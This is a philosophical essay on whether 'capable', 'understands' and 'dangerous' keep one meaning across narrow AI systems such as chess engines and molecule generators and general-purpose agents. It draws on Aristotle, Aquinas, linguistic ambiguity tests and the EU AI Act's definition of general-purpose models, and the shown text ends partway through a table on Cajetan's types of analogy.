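# Do "capable", "understands" and "dangerous" mean the same thing when said of narrow and of general AI systems?

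## The question, and what counts as a narrow or a general system

People describe chess engines, programs that design molecules and general-purpose AI agents as "capable" and "dangerous", and they also say that the agents "understand". Whether each word means the same thing when applied to different systems is an old question in the philosophy of language. According to *Medieval Theories of Analogy* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, twelfth-century theologians already wondered whether God is just in the same sense as Peter is. The question also matters in practice, because engineers use these words to compare AI systems and legislators use them to write rules.

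A chess engine takes a chess position, searches possible continuations, scores them and returns a move. Players call it capable because it beats them. They call it dangerous because one mistake against it loses them the game, but nobody outside the game is harmed.

A molecule generator takes a list of wanted properties, such as tight binding to one protein and low toxicity, and returns structures for chemists to make and test. Chemists call it capable if enough of those structures turn out to have the properties they asked for. People who call it dangerous worry that a user could ask for high toxicity instead.

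The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), which 96 experts wrote with Bengio as chair, uses "general-purpose AI" for AI that can perform a wide variety of tasks. It uses "agent" for a general-purpose system that can act, plan and delegate towards a goal with little or no human oversight. In December 2026 the models behind such agents include Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out between 9 and 17 November according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). This list will date quickly, since Amar Ujala, in *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026), counted twelve major models from four US companies in the six weeks to 18 November.

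Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 scores 89.3% on OSWorld 2.1, a test of operating a computer, and 74.2% with tools on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions. People say that an agent built on such a model understands because it takes instructions in ordinary language and often does what they meant. They call it dangerous both for what it might help a malicious person do and for what it might do when nobody is watching. Anthropic also offers the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5.2, with fewer cybersecurity and biology safeguards. It restricts that version mainly to organisations that pass a verification programme, so it evidently thinks that the danger depends on more than the network.

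### Univocal, equivocal, analogical

Aristotle opens the *Categories* by distinguishing two ways in which things can share a word. A word is *univocal* when we say it of several things with the same meaning. "Animal" is univocal when said of a human and an ox, because we would explain it the same way in both cases. A word is *equivocal* when we say it of several things with different meanings. Aristotle's example is "animal" said of a human and of a painting of a human, which is not alive. The example works better in Greek, where the word meant both an animal and an image. An English example is "bank", which can mean a river's edge or a lender.

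A word is *analogical* when we say it of several things with different but related meanings, one of which comes first. "Healthy" is an example. A dog is healthy because it has health, and its food is healthy because it helps to cause health in the dog. These explanations differ, so the word is not univocal, but its meanings are related, unlike those of "bank". The dog's health comes first, since nobody could explain what healthy food is without mentioning the health of an animal. Aristotle discusses this pattern in the *Metaphysics*, and medieval logicians fitted it into the scheme they took from the *Categories*.

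"Animal" means the same thing when said of a human and of an ox, even though the two are very different. So a list of differences between a chess engine and an agent, however long, does not show that "capable" has changed its meaning. A striking likeness does not show that the meaning is the same either, since "animal" has a different meaning when said of a painted human.

### Four things that "the same" can mean

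"The same" has several meanings of its own, and a good deal of talk at cross purposes comes from running them together. Someone who holds that two systems are capable "in the same sense" may be claiming any of these:

1. *Same meaning.* A competent speaker would explain the word in the same way in both cases.
2. *Same standard.* A thing has to reach the same level in both cases before the word applies.
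3. *Same underlying property.* The word picks out one and the same feature in both.
4. *Same mechanism.* The feature comes about in both through the same kind of parts and processes.

A five-year-old who is 120 centimetres high is tall, and an adult of that height is very short. For both the child and the adult, "tall" means roughly "of more than usual height for the group in question", which linguists call the comparison class. The property is also the same, since one tape measure works for both people. Only the standard differs, by about 60 centimetres. When we call a tower tall, the mechanism differs too, because steel and concrete do not grow as bones do, but the word has the same meaning and we can still measure the height with a tape measure.

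Humans and mantis shrimps both see, but by mechanisms that have little in common. A human eye focuses light through a single lens onto a retina with three kinds of colour-sensitive cone. A mantis shrimp has compound eyes on stalks, with about a dozen kinds of colour receptor in many species, and it can detect the polarisation of light, which humans hardly notice. Yet a biologist who says that the shrimp sees its prey does not seem to be using a special sense of "sees", because the shrimp, like a human, picks up information about distant things from the light that reaches its eyes.

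It is less clear whether humans and shrimp share one underlying property when they see. They do if seeing is using light to guide behaviour. But if seeing is having a certain sort of experience, nobody knows whether they share it, and anyone who takes that view may come to doubt that "see" ever had one meaning. People can therefore agree on how to use a word without settling what it refers to.

A word's meaning can also vary while the property involved stays the same. "Healthy" means different things when said of a dog and of its food, but both uses refer to the dog's health. Similarly, one person can call a chess engine strong by the standards of a school chess club while another calls the same copy weak compared with the latest engines, even though its mechanism and playing strength haven't changed.

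These cases show that a word can have the same meaning when applied to things that work differently, as "sees" does for humans and shrimps. So "capable" could mean the same of a chess engine, which searches a tree of moves, and a language model, which predicts text. But even if "capable" has one meaning, as its single dictionary entry suggests, the two systems need not have a place on a single scale. "Fast" keeps one meaning for a runner and a typist, though what is measured differs. Intuitions about examples are only a start, and settling whether a word really has one meaning takes proper tests.

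### Where the law draws the line between narrow and general

A narrow system performs one task or a small family of tasks, while a general-purpose system competently performs a wide range of distinct tasks. On these definitions, the chess engine and the molecule generator are narrow and the agent is general. Few people would dispute this, but harder cases need a rule, such as the one the European Union has had to write.

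The rule is in the AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence, which entered into force in August 2024. Strictly, it concerns *models*, the trained networks themselves, and not the *systems* that developers build around them by adding an interface, tools and instructions. Under Article 3(63), a general-purpose model must show "significant generality" and be "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks", and developers must be able to build it into many different downstream systems. The definition uses "capable", one of the three disputed words, without explaining it, so a reader cannot learn from it what the word means in a general system.

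The article also contains no test that a company could apply to its own model. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (July 2025) provides one. The Commission thought it unfeasible to list the required abilities because there are so many, so it chose a substitute that is easy to check. A model should count as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic) and it can generate language, or images or video from text.

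The figure of 10^23 FLOP measures training compute, which grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters in a model multiplied by the number of examples in its training data, so it reflects both. A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter for each token, or fragment of a word. By that rule, a model with a billion parameters reaches 10^23 FLOP after about 17 trillion tokens. Under a recital of the Act, that is the size at which a model trained on a large amount of data should count as general. The condition about outputs rests on the claim that models that generate language can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason. In the Commission's view, no other kind of output brings so wide a range of abilities.

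The European Commission calls compute an "imperfect proxy" for generality and capabilities, and it changed the compute threshold after a public consultation. Its *General FAQ* describes the criterion as "not an absolute rule". A model above the threshold is not general-purpose if it performs only a few tasks, and one below it is general-purpose if it performs many. The guidelines include worked examples of these exceptions.

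| Purpose of the model | Training compute (FLOP) | Meets the indicative criterion? | General-purpose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad range of language data | 10^24 | Yes | Likely yes |
| Language, but without a wide range of tasks | 10^22 | No | No |
| Transcribing speech | 10^24 | Yes | No, if that is all it does well |
| Increasing the resolution of images | 10^24 | Yes | No, if that is all it does well |
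| Generating music from text prompts | 10^24 | Yes | No, if that is all it does well |
| Playing chess or video games | 10^24 | No (wrong kind of output) | No |
| Modelling weather or physical systems | 10^24 | No (wrong kind of output) | No |

Every specialised model in the table has ten times the threshold compute, yet none counts as general. The range of tasks a model can do decides the matter, and the compute threshold mainly saves most companies from having to argue the point. The chess engine is listed almost by name. The molecule generator is not, and the nearest example is the model of physical systems. A generator might pass the test on outputs on a technicality, since many generators write molecules as strings of characters, but a model that only proposes molecules well would still be narrow, like the speech transcriber. The guidelines do not bind the courts, and only the Court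 of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act with authority.

The law draws a line between general-purpose models and others, but generality is a matter of degree. The legal terms "significant" and "wide" are words of degree, and the Commission describes models that generate images or video as typically narrower than language models, though they may still be general-purpose. Two models can therefore both count as general-purpose while one is more general than the other.

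A system's generality also depends partly on how finely we divide up what it does, and no one has a neutral way of doing that. The Commission treats playing "chess or video games" as a narrow set of tasks, but a model that played fifty very different video games could just as fairly be counted as doing one thing or fifty.

### What depends on the answer

The answer affects whether we can rank narrow and general systems together. Companies readily compare their own models. OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence*, from December 2026, studies how businesses take up "more capable" models, and it reports that weekly requests to the company's frontier models rose 3.5 times per active business user between April and November. GPT-5.6 was better than GPT-5.5 overall, but the size of the improvement varied between kinds of work, even though these are successive models from one company that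 do the same sort of office work. Across 19 departments, the correlation between the gain in test scores and the growth in use was only 0.34.

A chess engine plays far better chess than any person, but is it more capable than GPT-6.2 Astra? If "capable" has one meaning and one scale, the question has an answer. If it has one meaning but always needs a task to go with it ("capable at chess"), there is an answer for each task and perhaps none overall. If it means one thing for narrow systems and another for general ones, the comparison makes no sense.

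If these words change meaning between narrow and general systems, evidence about one kind may also fail to apply to the other. Suppose a laboratory shows that a molecule generator is capable of designing toxic compounds, and a commentator concludes that general-purpose agents, which are also "capable in chemistry", pose the same threat. That conclusion follows only if "capable" means the same thing in both cases. The generator's ability may be to propose new structures, and the agent's to explain known ones and help a novice through a procedure. Both abilities are worth worrying about, but they need separate tests. Likewise, the fact that superhuman chess engines have harmed nobody in decades is weak evidence about agents unless "superhuman" and "capable" mean the same thing for both.

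Legal rules also depend on whether these words mean the same thing for narrow and general systems. According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025), the law regulates AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities, so its two parts use different terms. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), the Commission's AI Office has been able since 2 August 2026 to demand documents from providers of general-purpose models, run evaluations, order corrections and issue fines, and providers of the most advanced models must address large-scale risks that include chemical and biological incidents. A specialised molecule generator may be more directly relevant to chemical weapons than a general assistant is, but its maker has no such duty under that part of the law, because the duty applies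 to general-purpose models. This difference may be a sensible choice or a gap. Legislators who preferred a single rule for "dangerous AI" would have to decide whether "dangerous" means the same thing for both kinds of system and, if not, whether their rule covers the generator, the assistant or neither.

### Three candidate answers

The *univocal* answer is that each word means the same thing for narrow and general systems. "Capable", for example, means able to do things reliably, whether the thing is winning at chess or running an office. Systems can still be capable to different degrees, just as a child and a tower can both be tall. Ordinary usage supports this answer, since it sounds natural to say that chess engines and agents have both become more capable.

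On the *equivocal* answer, the word has different meanings when applied to narrow and general systems. "Dangerous" means likely to win when said of a chess engine, and likely to hurt people or help others hurt them when said of an agent. If this answer is right, a careful writer would use two words, and would consider it a mistake to rank systems or draw inferences across the two meanings.

On the *analogical* answer, the meanings differ but are all related to a primary one. The obvious candidate for the primary meaning is the one that applies to people. If a machine understands, then, we can explain the sense in which it does only by reference to what it is for a person to understand. Someone who gives this answer needs to explain which use is primary and how the others relate to it, since which comparisons still hold will depend on that relation.

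The answer need not be the same for all three words. A person could consistently hold that "capable" has the same meaning for narrow and general systems (univocal), that "understands" has different but related meanings (analogical), and that "dangerous" has unrelated meanings (equivocal).

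## How to test whether a word has one meaning

Most people can use a word correctly without being able to say how many meanings it has. Aristotle collected tests for people in formal debates, who had to notice when an opponent switched from one meaning of a word to another. Linguists have since added more. All of these tests can mislead, but in different ways, so it helps to use several.

### Aristotle's tests

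Aristotle's *Topics* lists more than a dozen tests. The simplest is to compare opposites. The opposite of a sharp note is a flat one and the opposite of a sharp edge is a dull one, so "sharp" has different meanings for notes and edges. Aristotle also checks whether a word has an opposite in one use and none in another. The pleasure of drinking is the opposite of the pain of thirst, but nothing is the opposite of the pleasure of seeing that no unit exactly measures both the side and the diagonal of a square. He concludes that "pleasure" has more than one meaning.

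Negating a word can also show that it has more than one meaning. To "fail to see" may mean to lack sight, or to have sight and not be using it, so "to see" must also have two meanings, to have sight and to use it.

Another test is to define the word as it applies to each thing, remove the mention of the thing, and see whether the same words remain. A clear body has a certain colour, while a clear note is easy to hear. These definitions still differ without "body" and "note", so "clear" has two meanings. Aristotle warns that a definition can itself be ambiguous. What produces health and what is a sign of health might both be defined as "related commensurably to health", but "commensurably" would mean "in the right amount to produce health" in the first case and "such as to show health" in the second.

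Aristotle's last important test is whether the things a word describes can be ranked. If a word has one meaning, he says, then any two things it applies to either have the quality equally or differ in how much they have. A sharp flavour and a sharp note are not equally sharp, and neither is sharper than the other, so "sharp" has two meanings.

### Pens, wine and high notes

Aristotle discusses ranking at greater length in Book VII of the *Physics*, where he asks whether different kinds of change, such as moving and altering in quality, can be equally fast. He points out that we can't say which is sharpest out of a pen, a wine and the highest note in a scale, but we can say the highest note is sharper than the one next to it, because "sharp" means the same for both notes.

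Aristotle then notes that "much" seems to mean the same thing for water and for air, though he thinks we cannot compare them in that respect. He suggests that "much" may be equivocal after all. He also considers whether we cannot rank some things because the quality is in different kinds of thing. A horse and a dog both have their whiteness in their surfaces, so we can say which is whiter, whereas water and speech have nothing comparable to carry their clearness. Aristotle rejects this explanation because it would make every equivocal word univocal, since we could always say that sweetness or whiteness is one quality that happens to be in different things. The same objection applies to anyone who says, without further argument, that capability is one quality that happens to be in different machines.

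Aristotle next suggests that we can't always rank things by a word, even when it has only one meaning. One thing can be whiter than another, but it can't be more coloured, because colour comes in kinds. This is hard to reconcile with the rule in the *Topics* that two things can always be compared if a word applies to both in the same sense. If "coloured" has one meaning and still allows no ranking, then being unable to rank two things by a word doesn't prove that it means something different for each.

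Aristotle ends by warning that a genus, a broad class such as colour or motion, contains a hidden plurality and is not a real unity. The meanings of an equivocal word, he says, are sometimes far apart, like those of "sharp", but sometimes so closely related that the word seems to have only one. "Capable" could be such a word, and our feeling that it has one meaning would then tell us little.

### Does ranking prove a single meaning?

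People do rank AI systems by capability, and it is tempting to conclude that "capable" must therefore be univocal. Spelled out, the argument is:

1. We cannot rank things by an equivocal word.
2. Every word that several things share is either univocal or equivocal.
3. So if we can rank things by a word, that word is univocal.

Comay del Junco (2022), in *Aristotle on Comparison*, agrees that Aristotle held the first premise but rejects the second. She places words such as "healthy", whose meanings all refer to one primary case, between univocal and equivocal words. Her best evidence is in the *Metaphysics*, where Aristotle says that "being" has many meanings that refer to one thing and is not equivocal.

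The philosopher Christopher Shields, who takes Aristotle to require that a word have a single meaning for comparison, thinks Aristotle was denying in those passages only that "being" is equivocal by accident, as "bank" is. The *Topics* supports this reading, since it counts "healthy" as equivocal, but Comay del Junco thinks it more likely that Aristotle changed his mind.

The manuscripts of the *Physics* don't settle the matter, because they differ on the key sentence. In one version, things that don't share a word univocally can't be compared. In another, things that don't share it equivocally can be. Comay del Junco prefers the second version, partly because Aristotle questions that principle a few lines later. She adds that neither version covers words like "healthy".

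Her positive example comes from the *Protrepticus*, an early work that scholars have reconstructed from fragments. Aristotle says there that health is "more good" than the things that produce it, although the two are not good by the same definition. Health is good in itself, and exercise is good because it leads to health. Shields objects that "good" may have a single meaning here, such as "worth choosing". Comay del Junco replies that health and exercise are worth choosing for different reasons.

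This is a single example from a damaged text, and she admits her case is somewhat speculative, but her logical point doesn't depend on the example. Anyone who argues that a word has a single meaning because we can rank things by it has to show that no words fall between univocal and equivocal, and words like "healthy" make that hard to show.

She does not think all related meanings allow ranking. In the *Politics*, Aristotle considers the claim that one person is more tall than another is virtuous. He argues that if this made sense, one person could also be exactly as tall as another is virtuous, which he thinks is impossible because virtue is altogether better than height. So he refuses to rank individuals when all they share is a proportion, meaning that each stands high on its own scale. "The chess engine is better at chess than the agent is at chemistry" is a ranking of this kind. We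 can make sense of it by measuring both against the best humans, but then we are comparing how far each is from human experts.

### Two tests from linguistics

A sentence isn't ambiguous just because it can be taken in two ways. Zwicky and Sadock's *Ambiguity Tests and How to Fail Them* (1975) gives the example "My sister is the Ruritanian Secretary of State". "Sister" is general, which means that it has one meaning that leaves some differences open, such as whether the sister is older or younger than the speaker. "Parent" is also general, since it covers both mothers and fathers.

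One test is to say that a word both applies and doesn't apply to the same thing. "That dog isn't a dog; it's a bitch" makes sense, because "dog" can mean any canine or only a male one. "That lion isn't a lion; it's a lioness" is a contradiction, so "lion" has no separate meaning restricted to males. The medieval philosopher John Duns Scotus used contradiction in a similar way to define a univocal concept.

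Another test is to use a word or phrase once to describe two cases that call for different readings. "He tossed down his lunch" can mean that he ate it quickly or threw it to the ground. But "Morton and Oliver tossed down their lunches" can't mean that Morton ate his and Oliver threw his on the floor, except as a joke. Linguists call this punning effect *zeugma* and take it as a sign that the word or phrase has two meanings.

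The joining test misses an ambiguity when one meaning includes the other. Suppose I saw a male dog and Harold saw a female one. "I saw a dog, and so did Harold" is true and sounds normal, because the broad meaning of "dog" covers both animals. The test of affirming and denying detects this ambiguity, so there is good reason to use both.

### Where the tests go wrong

The harder cases involve polysemy. *Polysemy and Philosophy* (Liu 2025) starts from a common definition of a polysemous word as one form with two or more related senses. "Healthy" is polysemous, as are analogical words in general, although polysemy does not require one sense to be primary. "Bank" is not polysemous, because its meanings are unrelated. It is easy to mistake a general word for a polysemous one. Mandarin has different words for a father's mother and a mother's mother, but Liu notes that this doesn't make the English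 word "grandmother" ambiguous.

"He is healthy, and so is the food he cooks" is not a pun, even though the man and the food are healthy by different definitions. Many philosophers conclude from such sentences that the joining test fails for polysemy. Liebesman and Magidor (2022), in *Ambiguity Tests, Polysemy, and Copredication*, think this is too quick, because it assumes the sentence uses two meanings at once. They discuss "The book on the shelf is a bestseller", which seems to be about both a physical copy and a text. In their view, a text can itself be on a shelf because a copy of it is there, so "book" needs only one sense in that sentence.

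If a sentence applies a word to two things at once and sounds natural, that shows at most that the word has one sense in that sentence. It may have other senses elsewhere. An odd-sounding sentence is better evidence, but it can be odd for other reasons. Liebesman and Magidor point out that it is strange to say that *War and Peace* is well written and so is my last email, though nobody would blame the strangeness on an ambiguity in "well written". They also note that a word can produce odd sentences in these tests because its contribution changes with the context, and not only because it is ambiguous. "Tall" is such a word, since whether it applies depends on what the thing is compared with, and "capable" may be another.

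How a sentence sounds can be an unreliable test of whether a word has one meaning. Liu compares "The school caught fire when celebrating students' graduation", which sounds acceptable, with "The school caught fire when visiting the museum", which does not. Both seem to use "school" for a building and then for the people in it, so the number of meanings can't explain the difference.

### "Capable"

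The sentences about AI systems below are made-up examples, and the judgements about how they sound are informal. A survey of speakers would be stronger evidence.

"Capable" has the same opposite, "incapable", for all three kinds of system. Joining it produces no puns:

- "The chess engine is capable, and so is the molecule generator."
- "The chess engine is capable, and so is the agent."
- "The molecule generator is capable, and so is the agent."

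"The agent is capable, but it isn't capable" sounds like a contradiction. Adding tasks removes the contradiction, as in "capable at chess but not at chemistry", but this does not show that "capable" is ambiguous. Zwicky and Sadock point out that "She wore a sweater" does not have separate meanings for white and coloured sweaters just because we can add either adjective.

Ranking is less straightforward. "The agent is more capable than the chess engine" and "The agent is more capable than the molecule generator" both sound fine until somebody asks what the agent is more capable at. It is hard to say what would make "The molecule generator is more capable than the chess engine" true or false. Naming a task solves this, since "The chess engine is more capable at chess than the agent" is clear and easy to check. "Capable" therefore behaves rather like "coloured", since things are easier to rank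 once a particular colour, such as white, is named.

"Capable" may be general, with one meaning that leaves the task open, or it may have several meanings that are easy to miss, as Aristotle warned. The definition "able to do its tasks well" fits every system, but "well" might be as ambiguous as "commensurably". For the engine it means winning, for the generator it means proposing structures that work, and for the agent it means doing what the user intended. The tests do not show whether these are three meanings of "well" or three ways of satisfying one meaning.

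### "Understands"

The opposite of understanding a message is misunderstanding it, while the opposite of understanding a subject is being ignorant of it. "The agent misunderstood my request" is an ordinary complaint, but "The molecule generator misunderstood my request" is odd if the request was a table of numbers. So "understands" may have a different meaning when applied to messages than when applied to subjects. But people understand both, and an agent might too, so this difference doesn't separate narrow from general systems. Aristotle's distinction between having a power and using it doesn't separate them either. "The agent doesn't understand French" is about a power, and "The agent didn't understand that sentence" is about one occasion.

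Joined sentences sound natural when both systems are said to understand the same thing. Neither "The chess engine understands rook endings, and so does the agent" nor "The molecule generator understands toxicity, and so does the agent" is a pun. "The chess engine understands its subject, and so does the molecule generator" also passes the test. "The agent understands my jokes, and the chess engine rook endings" is slightly comic, but jokes and rook endings would be an odd pair even if one person understood both.

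"The chess engine understands chess better than the agent does" and "The agent understands chemistry better than the molecule generator does" also make sense, whether or not we believe them. To rank the two narrow systems, we would have to say something like "The chess engine understands chess better than the molecule generator understands chemistry", which is the kind of ranking by proportion that Aristotle rejected.

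Many people would accept the sentence "The chess engine understands the position, but it doesn't really understand it", which both affirms and denies that the engine understands. Liu reports a similar argument by Sarah-Jane Leslie, who uses sentences such as "Although Sally is a philosopher, she is not a real philosopher" to argue that some words have both a descriptive and a normative sense. "Understands" may be such a word, or "really" may just raise the standard, as it does in "really tall". Many people would say the same of the molecule generator or the agent, so a second meaning would probably distinguish people from machines rather than narrow systems from general ones. Definitions do not help yet, because speakers disagree about whether understanding has to include any experience.

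### "Dangerous"

The opposite of "dangerous" is "weak" for a chess opponent and "safe" for a molecule generator, which suggests that the word has two meanings, as "sharp" does. Joining the uses in one sentence gives the same result. "The chess engine is dangerous, and so is the molecule generator" and "The chess engine is dangerous, and so is the agent" sound like jokes if the engine is dangerous only as an opponent, while "The molecule generator is dangerous, and so is the agent" sounds serious. It also makes sense to say "The chess engine is dangerous, but it isn't dangerous: it will crush you, and nobody will get hurt".

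So "dangerous" seems to have one meaning inside a game and another outside it, but its meaning does not change with the generality of the system. A general agent can be a dangerous chess opponent, and we can say "At the board, the chess engine is more dangerous than the agent". If we are talking about real harm, "The agent is more dangerous than the chess engine" and "The molecule generator is more dangerous than the chess engine" are both sensible and very likely true. The generator is as narrow as the engine, yet in ordinary speech we call it dangerous in the same sense as the agent.

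People could also sensibly argue about the claim "The agent is more dangerous than the molecule generator." The definition "likely to lead to serious harm" fits both systems, but "lead to" covers different things. The generator does harm only if somebody makes the molecule it proposes, whereas an agent may act by itself. That could be a difference in meaning or only in how the harm comes about.

| Test | "Capable" | "Understands" | "Dangerous" |
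|---|---|---|---|
| Opposites | One meaning | Perhaps two, for messages and subjects | Two, inside and outside a game |
| Definitions | Undecided: "well" may be ambiguous | Undecided: experience may or may not be required | Two, inside and outside a game; undecided for generator and agent |
| Ranking | Clear once we name a task | Clear within one subject | Clear if we keep to one meaning |
| Affirming and denying | One meaning | Undecided: "really" may only raise the standard | Two, inside and outside a game |
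| Joining | No puns | No clear puns | Puns with the chess engine only |

"Healthy" is a useful check on the results for "capable". It has the same opposite, "unhealthy", for a dog and for its food, and "The dog is healthy, and so is its food" is not a pun. Yet the dog is neither healthier nor less healthy than its food. "Capable" gives much the same results when we name no task, so it could be analogical too. However, "This fish is healthy, but it isn't healthy" can be true, because a thriving fish can be full of mercury and so unhealthy to eat. The same sentence with "capable" can be true only if we switch tasks. This is some evidence that the meanings of "capable", if it has several, are not related in the way that those of "healthy" are.

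## Analogical terms in Aristotle, Aquinas and Cajetan

"Healthy" has several meanings but only one opposite, and it produces no puns, so the tests alone do not explain how such a word works. Aristotle sketched an explanation in a few lines of the *Metaphysics*. Medieval theologians worked it out in detail because they wanted to know what they meant when they called God wise.

### One primary case

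In *Metaphysics* IV.2, Aristotle observes that everything we call healthy is related to health. In the stock example, we call an animal's food healthy because it preserves the animal's health, and its urine healthy because it is a sign of that health. A vet who calls a dog's urine sample healthy means that the dog is well, since a sample can't be well or ill. Food and urine are related to health in different ways, but in both cases the health is the animal's. Scholars call this pattern *focal meaning*.

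Thomas Aquinas, a thirteenth-century theologian, built his account of religious language on this pattern. McInerny points out in *The Ratio Communis of the Analogous Name* (1962) that Aquinas stressed that the relations lead to a single thing, not just to a single definition. A human and an ox share a definition of "animal", but they are not both related to some third animal. The food and the urine are called healthy only because they are related to one thing, the dog's health.

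The other uses of "healthy" therefore depend on the dog's health. Food and urine share the word because each is related to the dog's health, not because they are related to each other.

A common source can also connect a word's different uses. We call a procedure medical, for example, because it is part of the work of someone who practises medicine.

Aristotle was mainly interested in "being". Socrates exists, and so does his beardedness, but it exists only as a feature of him. Philosophers call Socrates a *substance* and his beardedness an *accident*. Aristotle wanted to show that one science could study both, even though they do not exist in the same sense. His model was medicine, in which doctors study diets, drugs and symptoms together because they all bear on health.

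### Aquinas on calling God wise

Aquinas gives his best-known argument in the *Summa theologiae*, part I, question 13, article 5, which appears in English in *Analogy*, a collection of his texts. He first argues that "wise" is not univocal when we apply it to a man and to God:

1. An effect that falls short of its cause's power resembles the cause imperfectly, and what is single in the cause can be divided among its effects. Aquinas's example is the sun, which he thought produced many different forms on earth by a single power.
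2. Creatures are effects of this kind. Wisdom, power and goodness are separate in them but united in God.
3. When we call a man wise, we signify a quality distinct from his essence, his power and his existence.
4. When we call God wise, we do not mean to signify anything distinct from God's essence, power or existence.
5. So "wise" does not have the same meaning in both cases.

The argument depends on the doctrine that God is simple, meaning that he has no parts and no properties separate from himself. Someone who accepts the doctrine might still doubt the last step, because wisdom could exist differently in God and in a man without the word changing its meaning. Aquinas replies elsewhere that a house in a builder's mind and the same house in bricks share a form but are not houses in the same sense, because the form exists differently in each.

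An early text by Aquinas in *Analogy* makes this reply less convincing. Aquinas allows that "body" is univocal for a logician, who considers only what words signify, even when the word covers both perishable and imperishable bodies. Only someone studying how those bodies exist would deny this. By that standard, a difference in how wisdom exists is not enough to show that "wise" has two meanings for a logician.

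Aquinas then argues that the word is not purely equivocal either:

1. If words had unrelated meanings when applied to creatures and to God, any argument from creatures to God would commit the fallacy of equivocation.
2. In that case nobody could learn or prove anything about God from creatures.
3. But Aristotle proved many things about God, and St Paul writes that we understand God's invisible things through what God has made.
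4. So the words are not purely equivocal.

A sceptic will reject the third premise, but the argument still shows that a believer can't hold both that "wise" is purely equivocal and that we can learn about God from the world. In the *Summa contra gentiles*, Aquinas adds a reason that does not depend on any proof succeeding. Purely equivocal words apply to things with no order between them, as "dog" applies to an animal and a star, whereas creatures are related to God as effects to their cause. He also argues that even if "God is living" meant only that God is not lifeless, as some think, we would be denying the same thing of God as of creatures, so "living" would not be purely equivocal.

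Aquinas concludes that words said of both God and creatures are analogical. Medicine and urine are both called healthy because each is related to a third thing, the animal. God and creatures can't share a word in this way, because nothing comes before God. They share it because one is related directly to the other, as medicine is related to the animal it cures. Medieval philosophers disagreed about whether a proof can safely rely on a word with related meanings.

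### What a word signifies and how it signifies it

Aquinas distinguishes what a word signifies from its way of signifying. "Man" and "humanity" signify the same nature, as McInerny explains, but we can say that Socrates is a man and not that he is humanity. Similarly, "good" suggests that its subject has goodness as a property and has it for a time, which is true of creatures. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Aquinas thinks we should discount these suggestions when we call God good, since God is eternally identical to goodness itself. Discounting them still leaves a difference between God's goodness and ours, so this distinction can't replace the theory of analogy.

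An analogical term can have one order of priority in naming and another in reality. We learned to call people wise before we called God wise, so people come first in the order of naming. In Aquinas's view, God comes first in reality because human wisdom comes from God. "Healthy" shows a similar split. A medicine's power to heal comes before the health it produces in an animal, but we know that power only through its effect, so we call the animal healthy first.

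McInerny discusses another of Aquinas's examples, the Latin *verbum* ("word"). People first gave this name to spoken sounds, but a sound is a word only because it expresses a thought, which Aquinas calls an inner word. The inner word is therefore the primary case, even though it got its name later. By the same reasoning, human understanding is not necessarily the primary case just because people said "understands" of one another long before they had computers. An analogist needs to show that we can't explain the machine's understanding without referring to human understanding.

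### The definition test

Aquinas's rule for analogical words is that the primary thing "must be placed in the definition of them all". We can use this as a test by defining the use that seems secondary, without repeating the word, and checking whether the definition has to mention the primary case. We then define the primary case in the same way and check whether its definition has to mention the secondary one.

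"Healthy" passes the test when said of food. Its definition has to mention the animal's health, but we can define that health without mentioning food, perhaps as a body working as it should, so the dependence is one-way, as the theory requires. "Animal" fails the test when said of an ox and a human, because an ox is an animal in that it is a living thing that can sense, and this definition does not mention humans. "Bank" also fails, since a definition of a lender does not mention rivers. A word that fails the test is therefore not analogical in this way, but it may be either univocal, like "animal", or purely equivocal, like "bank".

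It is hard to decide what a definition has to mention. Defining healthy food as food with plenty of fibre and little salt leaves out health, but we would stop calling such food healthy if it turned out to make animals ill. We use fibre and salt to identify healthy food, but they are not what we mean by "healthy". The same check is useful for machines. "Reliably wins games" seems to explain what people mean by a capable chess engine, without mentioning capable people or capable agents. Anyone who thinks that "capable" is analogical has to show that this explanation implicitly refers to one of them.

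Aquinas uses the rule to argue that "being" is not univocal. The definition of an accident as a being mentions substance, because an accident exists in a substance. If "being" had one definition for both, the definition of substance as a being would have to mention substance too, which would make it circular.

Metaphors also pass the test. We can't explain what it means for a flowering meadow to "smile" without mentioning a human smile. The test shows that one use of a word depends on another, but not that the secondary thing really has the property. Aquinas therefore separates metaphors from words such as "good". Believers who call God a lion mean only that God acts with strength, as a lion does. But when they call God good, in Aquinas's view, they mean that goodness is really in God, not only that God causes it in creatures.

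### Why Aquinas tried proportionality and gave it up

Calling both food and a dog healthy is an example of *analogy of attribution*, in which things share a word because each is related to one primary case. In the earlier *De veritate*, Aquinas argued that this could not explain how words apply to God. He took attribution to require a definite relation between the things, such as two being double one. He held that no creature has a relation to God from which we could work out how perfect God is, because God is infinite.

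He turned instead to *analogy of proportionality*, in which things share a word because a relation in one matches a relation in the other. Six is to three as four is to two, since the first number in each pair is double the second, and we can see this without comparing six directly with four. Aquinas's example with words is "sight", which we use of both the eye and the mind, because understanding is in the mind as sight is in the eye. On this account, God's wisdom is to God as a man's wisdom is to the man, which we can say without measuring the distance between God and the man.

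The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this solution "deeply flawed". Proportionality requires the same relation on both sides, but the problem about God arose because the relations differ. A man *has* wisdom, whereas God is supposed to *be* wisdom. We also learn little from the comparison. If six is to three as some number is to two, we can work out that the number is four because it is the only unknown. With God there are two unknowns, God's nature and God's wisdom.

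Aquinas removed the obstacle that had led him to proportionality. In the *Summa theologiae* he says that "proportion" can mean a definite relation between quantities, such as double or treble, but can also mean any relation of one thing to another, including an effect's relation to its cause. A creature can have a proportion to God in this looser sense without letting us measure God. So in his later works he returned to attribution and tied it closely to causation. A creature's goodness comes from God's goodness and resembles it imperfectly.

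### Does the secondary thing have the property?

In 1498 the Dominican philosopher Thomas de Vio, known as Cardinal Cajetan, wrote a short book called *On the Analogy of Names*. He divided analogy into three types, one of which has two forms:

| Type | Example | Which things have the property? |
|---|---|---|
| Inequality | "Animal", of a human and a donkey | Both |
| Attribution | "Healthy", of a dog and its food | Only the dog |
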